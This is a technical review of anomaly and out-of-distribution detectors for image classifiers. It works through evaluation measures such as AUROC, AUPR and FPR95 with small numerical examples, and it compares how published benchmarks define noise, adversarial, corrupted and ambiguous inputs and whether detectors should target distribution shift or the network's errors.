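# Comparing anomaly detectors for neural networks across out-of-distribution, noise and adversarial inputs

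## What an anomaly detector does and how its success is measured

An anomaly detector for a neural network gives each input a score and flags inputs for which the network's answer should not be trusted. Most research on these detectors concerns image classifiers. A classifier has one output for each class it learned, and it assigns every image to one of those classes, whatever the image shows. A network trained on handwritten digits will label a photograph of a shirt as some digit, often with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a digit classifier given random noise had an average confidence of 91% in the digits it picked.

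A normal input, also called an in-distribution (ID) input, comes from the distribution a network was trained for. An anomaly detector tries to catch inputs that are not normal. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work with an already trained network and leave it unchanged. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) surveys detectors of this type and separates accidental anomalies from those an attacker designs. Anomalies fall into three broad families. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are meaningful natural inputs that contain none of the network's classes. Noise inputs consist of random values and depict nothing. Adversarial inputs are normal inputs that someone has slightly altered to make the network err. The borders between these families are partly a matter of choice. *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks*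 (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which tests all three, also counts as noise the "fooling images" that an algorithm evolves from meaningless patterns until a network classifies them confidently.

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, and in this report a higher score always means more anomalous. The detector flags an input when its score is above a chosen threshold. A flagged normal input is a false alarm, and an unflagged anomaly is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses, so a detector's error rates depend on the threshold.

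### The maximum softmax detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel's own detector needs nothing beyond the classifier's ordinary output. The last layer produces one raw number per class, the logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{anomaly score} = 1 - \max_i p_i$$

Papers usually report the largest probability itself, which is high for normal inputs. Subtracting it from one reverses the direction and keeps the ranking.

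A classifier that distinguishes cats, dogs and horses might produce logits of 4, 1 and 0 for a photograph of a cat. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The anomaly score, one minus the largest probability, is 0.064. A photograph of a lorry might produce logits of 2, 1 and 0.5, which give probabilities of 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140 and a score of 0.371. A threshold of 0.2 passes the cat and flags the lorry. If the lorry's cat logit had been 4 instead of 2, the largest probability would have been 0.926 and the score 0.074, so the lorry would have passed as a cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the overconfidence of classifiers to the exponential, because a modest increase in one logit can change the probabilities substantially.

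The detector can still work, because it depends on how confidence differs between inputs, not on its absolute level. The digit classifier was 91% confident on noise, but it was more confident on a random digit than on a random noise image about 90% of the time. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the classifier was more confident on a random CIFAR-10 image than on a random photograph of a scene 95% of the time.

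*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the method as a general-purpose baseline that was not trivial to beat. Newer detectors have beaten it on many tests, but it remains a standard point of comparison. One example is its use in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey of detectors for networks that process graphs.

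### Three measures on ten scores

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 6% of inputs are anomalies, a detector that never flags anything is 94% accurate. Researchers mostly use three other measures, which can all be computed from a small example. Suppose a ten-class classifier receives six normal inputs and four anomalies, and the maximum softmax detector scores them as follows.

| Anomaly score | Input | Normal inputs with a lower score | Precision down to this row |
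|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | anomaly | 6 of 6 | 1/1 |
| 0.50 | anomaly | 6 of 6 | 2/2 |
| 0.45 | normal | | |
| 0.35 | anomaly | 5 of 6 | 3/4 |
| 0.20 | normal | | |
| 0.15 | anomaly | 4 of 6 | 4/6 |
| 0.12 | normal | | |
| 0.08 | normal | | |
| 0.05 | normal | | |
| 0.02 | normal | | |

**AUROC** is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with half credit for a tie. It equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which gives it its name. The curve plots the share of anomalies flagged against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold is lowered. For example, four anomalies and six normal inputs make 24 pairs. If two of the anomalies score higher than all six normal inputs, one scores higher than five, and one scores higher than four, the anomaly has the higher score in 6 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/24, or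 0.875. Random scores give 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank anomalies as more normal than the normal inputs.

**The detection rate at 5% false alarms** is the share of anomalies that score above a threshold set so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. With only six normal inputs, a single false alarm is 17%, so the threshold must be 0.45, the highest normal score. Two of the four anomalies score above it, so the detection rate is 50%. Random scores would give 5%.

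**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. A common way to compute the area, which the graph survey also uses, is to go down the ranking, record the precision at each anomaly, and average these values. In this example, that gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.667)/4 = 0.854. Random scores would give roughly the share of anomalies in the test set, which is 0.4 here.

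### How two detectors swap places

These measures can disagree about which detector is better. In the next example two detectors score the same five normal inputs and five anomalies.

| | Scores of normal inputs | Scores of anomalies | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.95 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% | 0.71 |
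| Detector B | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.79 |

Detector A scores all five anomalies above four of the five normal inputs, so it orders 20 of the 25 pairs correctly. The fifth normal input has the highest score of all, so any threshold that avoids flagging it catches no anomalies. Detector B orders only 15 pairs correctly because it scores two anomalies below every normal input, but it scores the other three above every normal input, so a threshold can catch those three without a false alarm.

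The same thing happens in published results. Zhao and colleagues tested detectors on a CIFAR-10 classifier against an iterative attack that keeps changing the image well past the point where the network first misclassifies it. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the known classes, reached an AUROC of 76%. Another, based on density and uncertainty estimates, reached 52%, which is close to chance. But at a 5% false alarm rate, the Mahalanobis detector caught only 2.3% of the attacked images, while the other caught 11.8%. Neither is usable at that threshold, but selecting by AUROC alone would favor the detector that caught fewer attacks.

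For a single detector, the easier kind of anomaly to detect can also depend on the measure. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports results for the maximum softmax detector on a network trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. By AUROC, Gaussian noise looked easier to detect than shrunken photographs of other objects (84.3% against 72.2%). By detection rate, it was much harder. The detector flagged 20.8% of the photographs but only 0.8% of the noise images, fewer than random flagging would catch. The threshold was set by the least confident twentieth of normal images. Evidently most of the noise images scored as more anomalous than the typical normal image but less anomalous than that twentieth.

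The detection rate is more useful than AUROC to a user who has to set a threshold, because AUROC averages over many thresholds at which nobody would run a system. However, the detection rate depends on a single point of the curve, and so on a handful of extreme scores from normal inputs. Reporting both is common and takes little extra work.

Neither measure reflects how much error in the threshold a detector can tolerate. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out that a detector has a perfect AUROC if all anomalies score above all normal inputs, whether the gap is narrow or wide, although a slight error in the threshold would ruin the detector only if the gap is narrow. The paper proposes plotting both error rates against the threshold and averaging the areas under the two curves. This measure rewards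 a wide gap, but it requires scores between 0 and 1, and rescaling them changes the result, so it is awkward for comparing detectors with different formulas.

Their other complaint, which seems more important for tests with several kinds of anomaly, is that benchmarks often tune the threshold separately for each anomaly set, whereas a system in use has one threshold for all inputs. They therefore tested ODIN, Liang and colleagues' refinement of maximum softmax, with a single threshold set to give 5% false alarms on CIFAR-10. ODIN missed 4% of shrunken ImageNet photographs, 11% of photographs of scenes and 51% of house numbers, even though its AUROC on house numbers was 90%.

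### What changes when anomalies are rare

Test sets often contain about as many anomalies as normal inputs, but in use anomalies may be far rarer. Replacing each normal input in the first example with ten copies gives 60 normal inputs and the same four anomalies. The AUROC stays at 0.875, because the number of correctly ranked pairs and the total number of pairs both grow tenfold, to 210 and 240. The detection rate also stays at 50%. But precision at the third anomaly drops from 3/4 to 3/13, because ten normal inputs now rank above it instead of one, and precision at the fourth drops from 4/6 to 4/24. AUPR therefore falls from 0.854 to 0.599, although the detector has not changed.

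McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived formulas that locate the difference. Put a threshold $t$ at the score of each anomaly in turn. Let $F(t)$ be the share of normal inputs that score at least $t$, and $G(t)$ the share of all inputs that do. Then, averaging over the anomalies,

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \text{mean}\,F(t), \qquad \text{AUPR} = 1 - (\text{share of normal inputs}) \times \text{mean}\,\frac{F(t)}{G(t)}$$

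The proportion of anomalies appears in the formula for AUPR, both explicitly and inside $G(t)$, but not in the formula for AUROC. Dividing by $G(t)$ also gives extra weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where the detector flags few inputs. In the first example, swapping the normal input at 0.45 with the anomaly at 0.35 corrects the order of one pair, as does swapping the inputs at 0.20 and 0.15. Either swap raises the AUROC to 0.917, but the first raises the AUPR to 0.917 and the second only to 0.888.

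Researchers have long disagreed about which measure suits rare anomalies. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots mislead on unbalanced data because readers misjudge what a low false-alarm rate implies when normal cases are numerous. Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted AUPR as their second measure for a similar reason, and recent work on detectors still recommends it. McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that AUPR compares models better when positives are rare. In their analysis, AUPR suits uses where false alarms are serious and only the highest-ranked cases matter, but it gives those cases too much weight when a miss is the worse error. Saito and Rehmsmeier's point still holds for a user who must follow up every alarm and so needs to know the precision. That is a reason to compute precision at the expected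 rate of anomalies, but only a weak reason to rank detectors by AUPR, which depends on the rate in the test set.

An AUPR is hard to interpret without the proportion of anomalies in the test set. Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 95% both for CIFAR-10 against scenes and for film reviews against product reviews. The AUPR is 97% for the images, where anomalies make up 67% of the test set, and 60% for the reviews, where they make up 11%. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used one anomaly for every five normal inputs in all its experiments, which keeps its own figures comparable with one another. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, uses AUROC as its main threshold-free measure and AUPR as a secondary one. One of its weakest detectors scores higher than another by AUROC (0.539 against 0.495) but lower by AUPR (0.530 against 0.556),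 though values so near chance provide little information about either.

### Which class is "positive"

The terms for these measures come from medical and statistical testing, where a "positive" is whatever the test looks for. Researchers on anomaly detection have never agreed whether the positive is the anomaly or the normal input. The choice changes what terms such as "true positive rate" mean, but Hendrycks and Gimpel note that it does not change AUROC, provided the scores change sign when the labels are swapped.

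Zhao and colleagues (2021) count normal inputs as positives, so their true positive rate (TPR) is the share of normal inputs that the detector accepts. The same group's later paper, *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), counts anomalies as positives, so its TPR is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. The headline measure is therefore called "TNR at 95% TPR" in the first paper and "TPR at 95% TNR" in the second, where TNR is the true negative rate. Both names refer to the share of anomalies flagged when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. For maximum softmax on one CIFAR-10 network with shrunken ImageNet photographs as anomalies, both papers report 36.14%. The later paper's description of its measures spells out the old name and gives the new one in brackets after it.

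FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, so what it measures depends on which class is treated as positive. The last column below gives its value under each definition for the ten scores in the first example.

| Name | Positives | Quantity | Example of use | First example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNR at 95% TPR | normal inputs | anomalies flagged at 5% false alarms | Zhao and colleagues, 2021 | 50% |
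| TPR at 95% TNR | anomalies | anomalies flagged at 5% false alarms | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 50% |
| FPR95 | normal inputs | anomalies missed at 5% false alarms | Liang and colleagues | 50% |
| FPR95 | anomalies | false alarms when 95% of anomalies are caught | *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* | 33% |

The two versions of FPR95 can rank detectors in opposite orders. At 5% false alarms, Detector A from the second example misses every anomaly and Detector B misses 40%, so B is better. But to catch all five anomalies, A has to flag only one normal input in five, while B has to flag all of them, so A is better by that measure. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both versions in use in 2023, in papers that readers would naturally compare, and newer work has not resolved the ambiguity. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark on medical images, names anomalies as the positive class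 but then defines FPR95 at the point where 95% of normal data are classified correctly. Taken literally, that definition would always give 5%. *GOLD* (2025), a detector for graphs, gives both versions in a single paragraph.

From here on, this report treats anomalies as the positives and sets the threshold on normal inputs, at 5% false alarms. The threshold then stays the same when the anomalies change, which is necessary for comparing detectors across several families of anomalies. If an FPR95 counts normal inputs as the positives, subtracting it from 100% gives the detection rate at this threshold. An FPR95 that counts anomalies as the positives can't be converted, because it describes a different point on the ROC curve.

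## Kinds of anomaly, and what counts as a correct alarm

Computing an AUROC or a detection rate requires labeling every test input as normal or anomalous. Researchers disagree about which kinds of input count as anomalies, and about whether a detector should flag every unusual input or only those the network gets wrong.

### The families in two test suites

Zhao and colleagues divide anomalies into three families: OOD, adversarial and noise inputs. They exclude attacked and meaningless images from the OOD family so that the families don't overlap. The noise family contains images of random pixel values, and also fooling images that the network classifies with at least 99.9% confidence.

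*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) lists more kinds of anomaly. Its benchmark, BROAD, tests detectors on five families of anomaly, with normal data from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The paper calls all five families "out-of-distribution", a term that Zhao and colleagues reserve for unknown classes.

| Family in BROAD | Test images | Is one of the network's classes correct? |
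|---|---|---|
| Unknown classes | photographs from three existing collections | no |
| Adversarial perturbations | ImageNet images altered by two attacks, PGD and AutoAttack | yes |
| Synthetic images | 25 images per class from each of two generators, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion | yes, the class requested |
| Corruptions | ImageNet images with blur, added noise, snow or changed brightness, all at the highest of five strengths | yes |
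| Several labels | 2,000 photographs that each show at least two ImageNet classes | more than one |

The family of images with several labels was new to this field. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give the example of a system for finding dangerous objects that labels a photograph of a knife and a hat as "hat". To build the test set, they took photographs showing at least two of 17 suitable classes from another collection, COCO, and kept those with the most space taken up by the second-largest class. COCO photographs may differ from ImageNet ones in other ways, so they also built a control set of COCO photographs with only one such class each. Detectors performed close to chance on the control set, which suggests that the second object makes the test images detectable.

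The two lists share only unknown classes and adversarial inputs. BROAD contains no pure noise or fooling images, while Zhao and colleagues test no corrupted, synthetic or multi-label images. An average "over all kinds of anomaly" therefore covers different kinds of input in each paper.

Both lists also omit a family that *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) calls sub-class shift. Its example is a network that distinguishes apes from bears and receives an ape of a breed missing from its training images. The image is unlike any the network has learned from, but it contains a known class, so it is not OOD by Zhao and colleagues' definition, and nobody has degraded or attacked it.

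### Hard cases at the borders

These definitions combine what an image shows with how it came about, and the two can point to different families.

A fooling image looks like noise, but an algorithm has optimised it against the network, much as an attacker would. Zhao and colleagues classify it as noise because it does not start from a normal image. On one of their CIFAR-10 networks, the maximum softmax detector caught 49.6% of uniform noise images at a 5% false alarm rate, but none of the fooling images. The algorithm had raised the probability that this detector uses, so the fooling images scored at most 0.001. Because fooling images are classified as noise, an average over the noise family would hide this difference.

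"Gaussian noise" can refer to two families of input. Zhao and colleagues test on images made only of noise, while BROAD adds noise to photographs. A noisy photograph keeps its class and so counts as a corrupted input, though the network may no longer recognise that class. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified only 5.7% of BROAD's noisy photographs correctly, compared with 43% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. As more noise is added, a photograph eventually becomes pure noise, and no particular noise strength separates the two families. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) raise the same problem for brightness in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, asking whether a heavily brightened photograph of a dog should still be labelled "dog".

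Zhao and colleagues define adversarial inputs by the attacker's intention, so an input still counts as adversarial if the attack fails and the network's answer doesn't change. Guérin and colleagues ask about the opposite case, in which someone changes random pixels and causes a few extra misclassifications. An observer who sees only the image cannot tell whether an attack or a faulty camera changed the pixels.

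An attacker can also perturb an OOD image. The result fits none of Zhao and colleagues' families because it is no longer natural, did not start from a normal input, and is not meaningless. The network's answer was already wrong before the perturbation, so the attacker can gain only a particular wrong answer or a lower anomaly score. Attacks that lower the anomaly score target the detector itself, and a later section covers them.

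### Shift detection and error detection

The other disagreement concerns what a detector is for. Under shift detection, it should flag every input that does not come from the normal distribution. Under error detection, it should flag every input that the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues define both targets by describing a perfect detector, which outputs 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise:

$$m^*_{\text{shift}}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in D_{\text{ID}} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad m^*_{\text{error}}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(x) = \Omega(x) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

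Here $D_{\text{ID}}$ is the set of normal inputs, $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. Only the definition of error detection includes $f$, so replacing the network changes which alarms are correct under error detection but not under shift detection. Guérin and colleagues call error detection "out-of-model-scope" detection, and Jaeger and colleagues call it failure detection.

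Guérin and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat at the strongest of several brightness settings. The network still classifies it as a cat. If a detector flags the image, the alarm is correct under shift detection, because the image is much brighter than the training data, but false under error detection, because it discards a correct answer. They also show an unaltered photograph of a frog that the network classifies as a ship. An alarm on the frog would be false under shift detection and correct under error detection.

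| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Normal input | both targets: accept | shift detection: accept; error detection: flag |
| Shifted input | shift detection: flag; error detection: accept | both targets: flag |

The network cannot correctly classify noise or inputs from unknown classes, so for these anomalies the two targets differ only on the normal inputs that the network misclassifies. For corrupted, synthetic and adversarial inputs, the targets can also differ on the anomalies themselves.

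Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should detect the network's errors, because its purpose is to stop wrong answers before they cause harm. In their view, researchers adopted shift detection as a proxy, assuming that a network answers correctly on inputs like its training data. A proxy is useful when the target is hard to measure, but researchers have labelled test images and can check directly whether the network is right.

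They also object that nobody can say where the normal distribution ends. Their network correctly classified 93.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. As brightness increased, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and there is no obvious point at which to start calling the images anomalous. Jaeger and colleagues make a related complaint that, under labels based on shift, a detector gets credit for accepting normal images even when the network misclassifies them.

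The best argument for shift detection comes from applications where the origin of an input matters in itself. Guille-Escuret and colleagues mention systems that must tell synthetic images from authentic ones, and security teams that want to know about failed attacks as well as successful ones. They report that ResNet-50 classified 88.6% of the BigGAN images correctly, compared with 74.2% of real ImageNet photographs. A perfect error detector would flag a smaller share of the generated images than of the real ones, so it would be useless for keeping generated images out.

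Shift detection also gives every network and detector the same labels. Jaeger and colleagues favour error detection, but note that its labels depend on the network. Some detectors require a change to how the network is trained, which changes the images it gets wrong, so each detector ends up with its own test set. A detector can then look good because its network makes errors that are easy to spot.

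Another problem with error detection is that it judges each answer by whether it turned out to be right. If a network is right on 38% of strongly brightened images, a right answer on one of them may owe a lot to luck, yet a detector gets full credit for accepting it. This matters more to a user deciding whether to rely on a single answer than it does over a large test set.

Error detection better suits someone who acts on a classifier's answers, while shift detection better suits someone who screens inputs for forgeries, attacks or faulty cameras. Many papers give error detection as their purpose but then test shift detection, a practice that both Guérin and colleagues and Jaeger and colleagues criticise.

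### Attacks that fail

The choice of target matters a great deal for adversarial inputs because attacks succeed at very different rates. Guille-Escuret and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and a vision transformer with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, and with PGD (projected gradient descent), which alters an image in many small steps that increase the network's error while keeping every pixel within a set distance of its original value. They computed the changes on the network under test in the white-box tests and on the other network in the black-box tests. The table gives the share of images each network still classified correctly.

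| Network | Unaltered | White-box PGD | White-box AutoAttack | Black-box PGD | Black-box AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 39.3% | 28.2% | 68.0% | 43.3% |
| Vision transformer | 85.3% | 0.4% | 50.8% | 77.1% | 65.8% |

A detector that flags every image altered by white-box PGD would be perfect under shift detection on both networks. Under error detection, it would still be almost perfect on the vision transformer, but about two in five of its alarms on ResNet-50 would be false, because the network classified those images correctly.

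However, the ResNet-50 figure for white-box PGD is doubtful. The main text gives 39.3%, but an appendix gives 2.2% for what appears to be the same test, which would mean that almost no attacks failed. The black-box results are a safer example because the main text and the appendix agree on them to within a percentage point. ResNet-50 was right on 68% of the images altered by black-box PGD, only about six points lower than without an attack. Under error detection, two thirds of the alarms on these images would be false. Most of the rest would probably be for images that the network also got wrong without the attack.

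Detection rates for the same attack on two networks can therefore measure performance on quite different tasks. Guille-Escuret and colleagues deal with this by reporting results for both targets. For error detection, they keep only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards, and compare them with their originals.

### What a perfect shift detector would miss

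Guérin and colleagues tested how well shift detection works as a proxy for error detection by simulating a shift detector that never makes a mistake. Suppose a test set has 1,000 unaltered images and 1,000 at the first increased brightness level. By their figures, the network gets 63 of the unaltered images and 196 of the brightened ones wrong. A perfect shift detector flags all the brightened images and nothing else. It catches 196 of the 259 errors, a recall of 76%, but also discards 804 right answers, so its precision is 20%.

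With equal numbers of normal and shifted images, and with $a_n$ and $a_s$ for the network's accuracy on each, the perfect shift detector has

$$\text{precision} = 1 - a_s, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1 - a_s}{(1 - a_s) + (1 - a_n)}$$

when judged on errors. For unknown classes $a_s$ is zero, so precision is perfect. Recall is still only 94% for a network with a normal accuracy of 93.7%, because the detector accepts all of the network's ordinary mistakes. Recall falls as the network gets worse at its normal task. It also falls as the shift gets milder, because a mild shift adds few errors to those ordinary mistakes.

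The experiment used three sets of normal images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN), each with three sets of unknown classes, three corruptions and three attacks. With two network designs, this made 54 combinations. For unknown classes, the perfect shift detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors (median recall was below 93%). Recall was even lower for corruptions and attacks, and precision also dropped because the network was often right on those images.

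These percentages depend on the proportion of shifted inputs in the test set. If shifted inputs are rarer in use than in these tests, mistakes on normal inputs make up a larger share of all errors, and a perfect shift detector catches a smaller share. If the network is highly accurate on normal inputs and most shifted inputs belong to unknown classes, whether an input is shifted is a good proxy for whether the network gets it wrong.

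The target can also affect how researchers build a detector. Many detectors learn what is normal from the network's training images, including those the network misclassifies. Guérin and colleagues removed the misclassified images (127 of 50,000 for their CIFAR-10 network) before fitting Outside-the-Box, a detector that draws a box around the internal features of each class and flags anything outside it. Average recall on errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small, but removing the images takes almost no effort, and a few outlying images can enlarge a box considerably.

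### Whether the target changes the ranking

This dispute would not affect the choice of the best detector if both targets produced the same ranking, but the evidence on whether they do is conflicting. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors across their 54 combinations and found different patterns of wins and losses under the two targets. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall under error detection but not under shift detection. ReAct, which clips unusually large internal values before computing a score, also showed its advantage most clearly under error detection. They concluded that shift detection is not a reliable way to choose an error detector.

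Guille-Escuret and colleagues reported the opposite for attacks and corruptions. They found the relative performance of detectors "remarkably consistent" between the two targets, and suggested that there may be no need to sacrifice one for the other.

Part of the conflict comes from how the two groups set up error detection. Guérin and colleagues count every error as an anomaly and every right answer as normal, whatever the source of the image. Guille-Escuret and colleagues compare misclassified shifted images with correctly classified normal ones. This leaves out shifted images the network gets right and normal images it gets wrong, which are the cases on which the targets disagree. Some of the consistency therefore comes from the test's design. Guérin and colleagues also set each detector's threshold to maximise F1, a combination of precision and recall, while BROAD uses AUROC.

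Maximum softmax is an exception to the overall pattern in BROAD's results. On both networks, it ranked higher among the 17 existing detectors under error detection than under shift detection. For corruptions it rose from 14th to 5th on ResNet-50 and from 15th to 4th on the vision transformer, and it also gained places on attacks. Maximum softmax gives a low anomaly score to an image that the network still classifies confidently and correctly, which is a mistake only under shift detection.

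The contrast is sharper for errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which BROAD tests separately. On the vision transformer, maximum softmax separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 89%. A version of the Mahalanobis detector that averages distances over all layers reached only 55%, although it was the best existing detector of both attacks and corruptions on that network. Distance from the training data is evidently a weak predictor of which normal images the network will get wrong.

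Jaeger and colleagues ran a broader test of error detection, with six sets of normal images that included tissue samples and wildlife photographs. Their shifts covered corruptions, sub-classes and unknown classes. Their main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among the inputs a detector accepts, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a detector ranks four images from least to most anomalous, and the network misclassifies only the third. The error rate is 0 if the detector accepts one or two images, 1/3 if it accepts three and 1/4 if it accepts all four, so the average is 0.146. Ranking the misclassified image last would reduce this to 0.063. A network that classified all four images correctly would score 0 with any detector. AURC therefore improves with both a better detector and a better network, which removes the advantage a detector would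 get from a network whose errors are easy to detect.

No method tested beat the softmax baselines across the full range. Either plain maximum softmax or a version averaged over 50 passes, with parts of the network randomly switched off each time, was best or close to best on normal images and on every shift except unknown classes. For example, on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs from TinyImageNet as unknown classes, the Mahalanobis detector had an AURC of 0.185 against 0.208 for maximum softmax (lower is better). On corrupted CIFAR-10 images it was worse, at 0.016 against 0.010. On unshifted wildlife photographs its AURC was 0.188, more than twice that of maximum softmax.

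Jaeger and colleagues remove misclassified normal images when they test unknown classes, to keep the focus on new classes. They therefore do not penalise a detector in these tests for missing the network's ordinary mistakes. Specialised detectors did lead on unknown classes under this rule, but mostly on images very unlike the training data, and the lead largely disappeared for unknown classes that resemble the known ones.

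They also found that rounding can make maximum softmax perform worse. At the usual 32-bit precision, many high probabilities round to exactly 1, so the detector cannot rank those images against each other. Switching to 64 bits raised its AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 from 86% to 95% with a vision transformer, but changed almost nothing with a convolutional network. Rounding may explain part of the improvement that some papers report over this baseline.

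These experiments used networks from 2022 or earlier, and the detectors could rank differently on a newer network. The targets would still differ logically, because any network that makes ordinary mistakes or gets some shifted inputs right will have images in the disputed categories.

### Inputs with more than one right answer

Both targets assume that each normal input has a single correct class, but a badly written digit may be a 3 or an 8, and more training will not settle which. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero given everything visible in the image. BROAD's photographs with several labels are different because they clearly show more than one object, such as a knife and a hat.

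Ambiguous images are scarce in standard test sets. Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 MNIST digits for which a classifier spread its probabilities most evenly, and found only 18 that looked possibly ambiguous. They therefore generated their own with a network that learns a compressed representation of two classes and produces images that lie between them. A classifier trained with these images ranked the labelled digit first 53% of the time and in its top two 98% of the time, roughly as expected if the images were ambiguous between two classes.

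They then tested 16 detectors on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, using four network designs, each trained five times. The anomalies were the ambiguous images and adversarial, corrupted and "invalid" ones. An invalid image, such as a shirt given to the digit network, has no correct class, so it is OOD in Zhao and colleagues' sense. Weiss and colleagues use "OOD" more broadly, for any input that the training data represent poorly. The table gives average AUROCs for four of the detectors, with MNIST first and Fashion-MNIST second.

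| Detector | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

Softmax entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs an image, and a poor reconstruction gives a high anomaly score. The softmax detectors were the best on ambiguous images and mediocre on the rest. The Mahalanobis detector was strong on the other three kinds but much worse than chance on ambiguous images, which it scored as more normal than ordinary digits. The autoencoder detected clothing given to a digit network almost perfectly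 but did no better than chance on digits given to a clothing network. Weiss and colleagues suggest this is because a model trained to reconstruct complex images can also reconstruct simple ones.

The Mahalanobis detector's low score on ambiguous images is partly due to the experiment's design. Weiss and colleagues included ambiguous images in the training data, so these inputs are normal by their own definition. If the goal is shift detection, the detector is right to accept them. It fails only if the goal is to warn that the network's answer is little better than a guess. The generated images are also small and grey, and some could not occur in reality, such as a blend of a shoe and a bag. The exact figures may not carry over to photographs, but the conflict between the two goals probably does, because a photograph can also be ambiguous even when it resembles the training data.

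Weiss and colleagues use a medical example to show why the right response to an alarm depends on the kind of anomaly. If an ultrasound image shows an implant that the training data lacked, a human expert can label the image, and the network can then be trained on it. If the image is ambiguous, the system can give the patient a probability, and more training will not help. If the image is not an ultrasound at all, the system should reject it.

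A single anomaly score may not be enough to choose between these responses. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that existing detectors separated each family from normal CIFAR-10 images well, but gave the different families heavily overlapping scores. Neither a clustering method nor a trained classifier could reliably identify the family from these scores.

### Newer versions of the target

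Several later papers have adopted error detection or a variant of it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, has the monitor reject misclassified inputs whether or not they come from the training distribution. *TrustLoRA* (2025) requires a detector to reject both inputs from unknown classes and misclassified corrupted inputs, and to accept only correctly classified inputs from known classes. It criticizes ordinary OOD detection for accepting misclassified inputs from known classes.

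Work on camera-based aircraft landing has changed the definition further. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats an input as within a model's scope if the model is acceptably accurate on it. This definition also works when the model outputs a number, such as a distance, and its errors vary in size.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses almost the same term for a different test, which checks whether the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features its predictions normally rely on. If they are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks ordinary and the output confident. Flagging an accurate answer reached without those features would be a correct alarm under this test but a false alarm under error detection. The test thus addresses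 the problem of lucky answers, but it depends on having identified the right features.

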